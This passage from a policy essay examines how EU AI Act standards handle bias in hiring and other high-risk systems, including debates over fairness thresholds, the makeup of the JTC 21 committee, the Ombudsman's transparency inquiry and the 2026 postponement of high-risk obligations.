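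Suppose one version of a hiring program finds 90 of 100 qualified men and 70 of 100 qualified women, while another finds 75 of each. The first finds ten more qualified people overall, but the second treats the two groups alike. Engineers can measure both versions reliably, but they have no special authority to decide which to use.

A recent dispute about Facebook shows why Gornet and Maxwell leave rights violations, which depend on context, to judges. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements in France without targeting either sex. Facebook showed the advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and the one for mechanics 6% of the time. Its owner, Meta, argued that the system was reaching the people most likely to be interested, like a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found the system discriminatory,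 and Meta rejected the French decision. A standard could specify how to measure such a disparity, but it could not settle whether the comparison with a sports magazine is a good defence.

They also object to numerical limits in principle. A product standard can set the temperature a fire door must withstand, but an AI system's results depend heavily on its data and the situation in which it is used. A limit on unfairness would also seem to officially permit some discrimination, and a company that barely met the limit could call its product fair enough and stop improving it.

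These are good reasons not to set a single number for every kind of AI, but less convincing reasons to have no numbers at all. If the standard sets no limit, the provider chooses its own, as the bias draft shows. One company might allow a gap of two points and another a gap of ten, and both could claim the presumption if the Commission cites the standard in its present form. A judge would consider whether a ten-point gap is acceptable only if somebody sued.

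Setting a limit also need not make everything within it lawful. A speed limit, for example, does not make it lawful to drive at that speed in fog. Similarly, a maximum gap in error rates could keep the worst products off the market, but courts could still find that a product within the limit was discriminatory. Lawmakers would have to state this clearly, because companies would certainly cite the limit in their defence.

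The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed "ethical disclosure by default". As Gornet and Maxwell describe it, standards would ensure that users, regulators, judges and others get the information they need to assess a system in its context. The provider of the hiring program would have to disclose that the program misses 30% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, and say which metric the provider chose and why. A judge could then decide whether that is acceptable for the job.

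The bias draft covers much of the right information, but few people get to see it. Napolitano points out that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, and that applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or what errors it considers acceptable. Publishing a summary would be a fairly easy improvement. New York's experience with published hiring audits suggests that the summary should also state where the data came from, and that employers should not decide for themselves whether they have to publish.

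Bisconti and Galisai defend a bigger role for standards. They argue that a duty to manage risk remains a general principle until somebody turns it into tasks and records that an auditor can check. They propose general standards that define processes, test methods and the form of the evidence, and sector-specific standards that add the thresholds. For example, a miss rate that is acceptable in a system that moderates online comments would be unacceptable in one that helps to diagnose disease.

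Their proposals for the general layer would address some practical problems. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so two laboratories would check that a measured property stays stable rather than expect identical outputs. They could agree beforehand whether, for example, finding dangerous advice in 2.1% of answers and in 2.4% counts as the same result. For facial recognition, the proposals include logs that record the threshold, the database and the person who confirmed a match. Such logs would not have prevented Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, but they would have made it easier to find out what went wrong.

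The disagreement with Gornet and Maxwell is about the sector layer. Some thresholds there are ordinary safety limits, such as the share of emergencies that a medical triage tool must recognise. But Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that a clinical standard could require a tool's confidence estimates to be reliable across specified demographic groups. That is a fairness requirement, and it seems reasonable because a doctor who reads "80% certain" needs it to mean the same for every patient.

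Medicine has regulators and assessment bodies that could choose such a threshold and defend it in public. Hiring has fewer such bodies, so a committee of vendors might again end up writing the sector layer. The two-layer model works best if a public authority responsible for the sector sets the fairness limits and the standards body specifies how to test whether systems meet them.

### Who sits on the committee

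In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The committee's online list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Outsiders have to trace employers through other sources, and consultants' clients are even harder to find.

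The Commission countered with a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025, which found that civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

The two results are closer than they look. In the campaigners' count, about 79 members came from companies and consultancies and 64 from elsewhere. If just eight self-employed consultants had described themselves as independent, the company and consultancy members would have been in the minority. The membership may also have changed between the counts, and a questionnaire covers only those who answer it.

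Neither figure measures influence. National standards bodies cast the final votes, not individual experts. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a small charity may have one person reading drafts in the evening. But groups outside big business hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for this work, though ANEC's grant, which averages €1.37 million a year, covers all its work, not just AI.

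The Commission also argues that writing these standards takes industry expertise and that companies will be their main users. This argument is convincing for the format of a log file, but much less so for deciding which groups a bias test must cover, because the people a system rejects have at least as much at stake as its vendor.

In January 2026, the European standards bodies reached an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises EU institutions and governments. The private committee that writes the standards needs the agency's expertise. Gornet and Maxwell cite concerns that standards bodies are not equipped to assess fundamental rights. But the committee can still reject the agency's advice, and receiving it does not give the committee the authority of a legislature.

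### What the Ombudsman decided

Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents of JTC 21. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and asked the Commission how it monitored the standards (Anjinho, 2025). In *James Elliott*, the court had relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor standards work in detail.

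The Commission replied that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of technical detail. But the Commission opposed releasing the committee's papers. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it appears in the Official Journal, so the public's right to read finished standards does not extend to drafts and minutes. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

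People gain a legal right to read the rules only after the committee has made its choices. They can comment on a complete draft during the public enquiry, but they cannot see which options the experts rejected or who argued for them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho observed that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

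The decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society. Anjinho still made a series of suggestions, and the announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised the request for more openness.

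The finding clears only the Commission, because the complaint was about how it supervised CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since engineers may be more willing to admit a product's weaknesses if competitors cannot quote them. But this does not justify keeping the engineers' employers secret. CEN and CENELEC could publish affiliations and a summary of the main disagreements without publishing every remark.

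### Late standards and the postponed law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

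The regulation lists late standards as one reason for the delay. Common specifications and alternative guidance were also late, and governments had been slow to set up national authorities. Faster work in JTC 21 might therefore not have prevented the delay. But companies could in principle have complied without any standards, so the postponement is good evidence that lawmakers had come to treat the voluntary standards as a practical necessity.

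The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have tied the law even more closely to the standards. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, a transition period would have begun once standards and common specifications were available, with December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III systems. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which was better because a private committee's progress would otherwise have helped determine when people received legal protection.

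Supporters of the delay can reasonably argue that a small company should not have to guess what a regulator will accept. But in the meantime, high-risk systems can assess people without meeting the new requirements, and for some people this will last longer than 16 months. If a provider lawfully puts a hiring program on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the products fairer.

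In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform standard-setting in general by replacing the EU's 2012 regulation on standards. It wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines, accept specifications from outside the official bodies under certain conditions, and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe.

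Shorter procedures could help civil-society groups, which cite the length and cost of the process among their main difficulties. But the proposal could also weaken their position, because consumer and trade-union experts may have had no part in writing a specification that the EU accepts from an industry consortium. Requiring outside specifications to go through the same public comment as harmonised standards would reduce that risk. Even four years is a long time in AI, which is another reason to put methods in the standard and numbers somewhere easier to update.

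### What the law can do besides relying on standards

The AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, including where they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission issues these technical requirements itself, without relying on the standards committee, and following them also creates a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

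Common specifications could solve part of the authority problem because the Commission, unlike a committee of experts, answers to the European Parliament. Voters and courts would know whom to hold responsible. The Commission would still need JTC 21's technical knowledge, and a fairness limit it set would be no more accurate than one set by engineers.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They have to identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks and the arrangements for human oversight. A city that planned to use a model like Smart Check would have to consider its own applicants and caseworkers, whom the developer may never have met. But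 an ordinary private employer that buys a hiring program does not have to make this assessment, so the duty does not apply to many of the employers that New York's law is meant to cover.

The European Union has also made it easier for deployers to look for bias. Testing for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to deployers, on the ground that their actions can also cause bias. A hospital could use ethnicity data to check whether staff respond equally quickly to alerts about patients of different ethnic groups. It would first have to show that other data, such as synthetic records, would not be adequate. It would also have to restrict access to the ethnicity data and delete it after correcting the bias.

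Finally, market surveillance authorities can investigate products after they go on sale. If a high-risk system complies with all the Act's requirements but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authorities can order the provider or deployer to remove the risk.

That power depends on someone noticing the harm. The Court of Justice ruled on the credit scores of SCHUFA, a German agency, because a person who had been refused a loan challenged the decision. Most rejected job applicants never learn that a program ranked them or what error rate its developer considered acceptable. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. They could ask for the bias profiles of the most widely used hiring programs without waiting for an applicant to complain.
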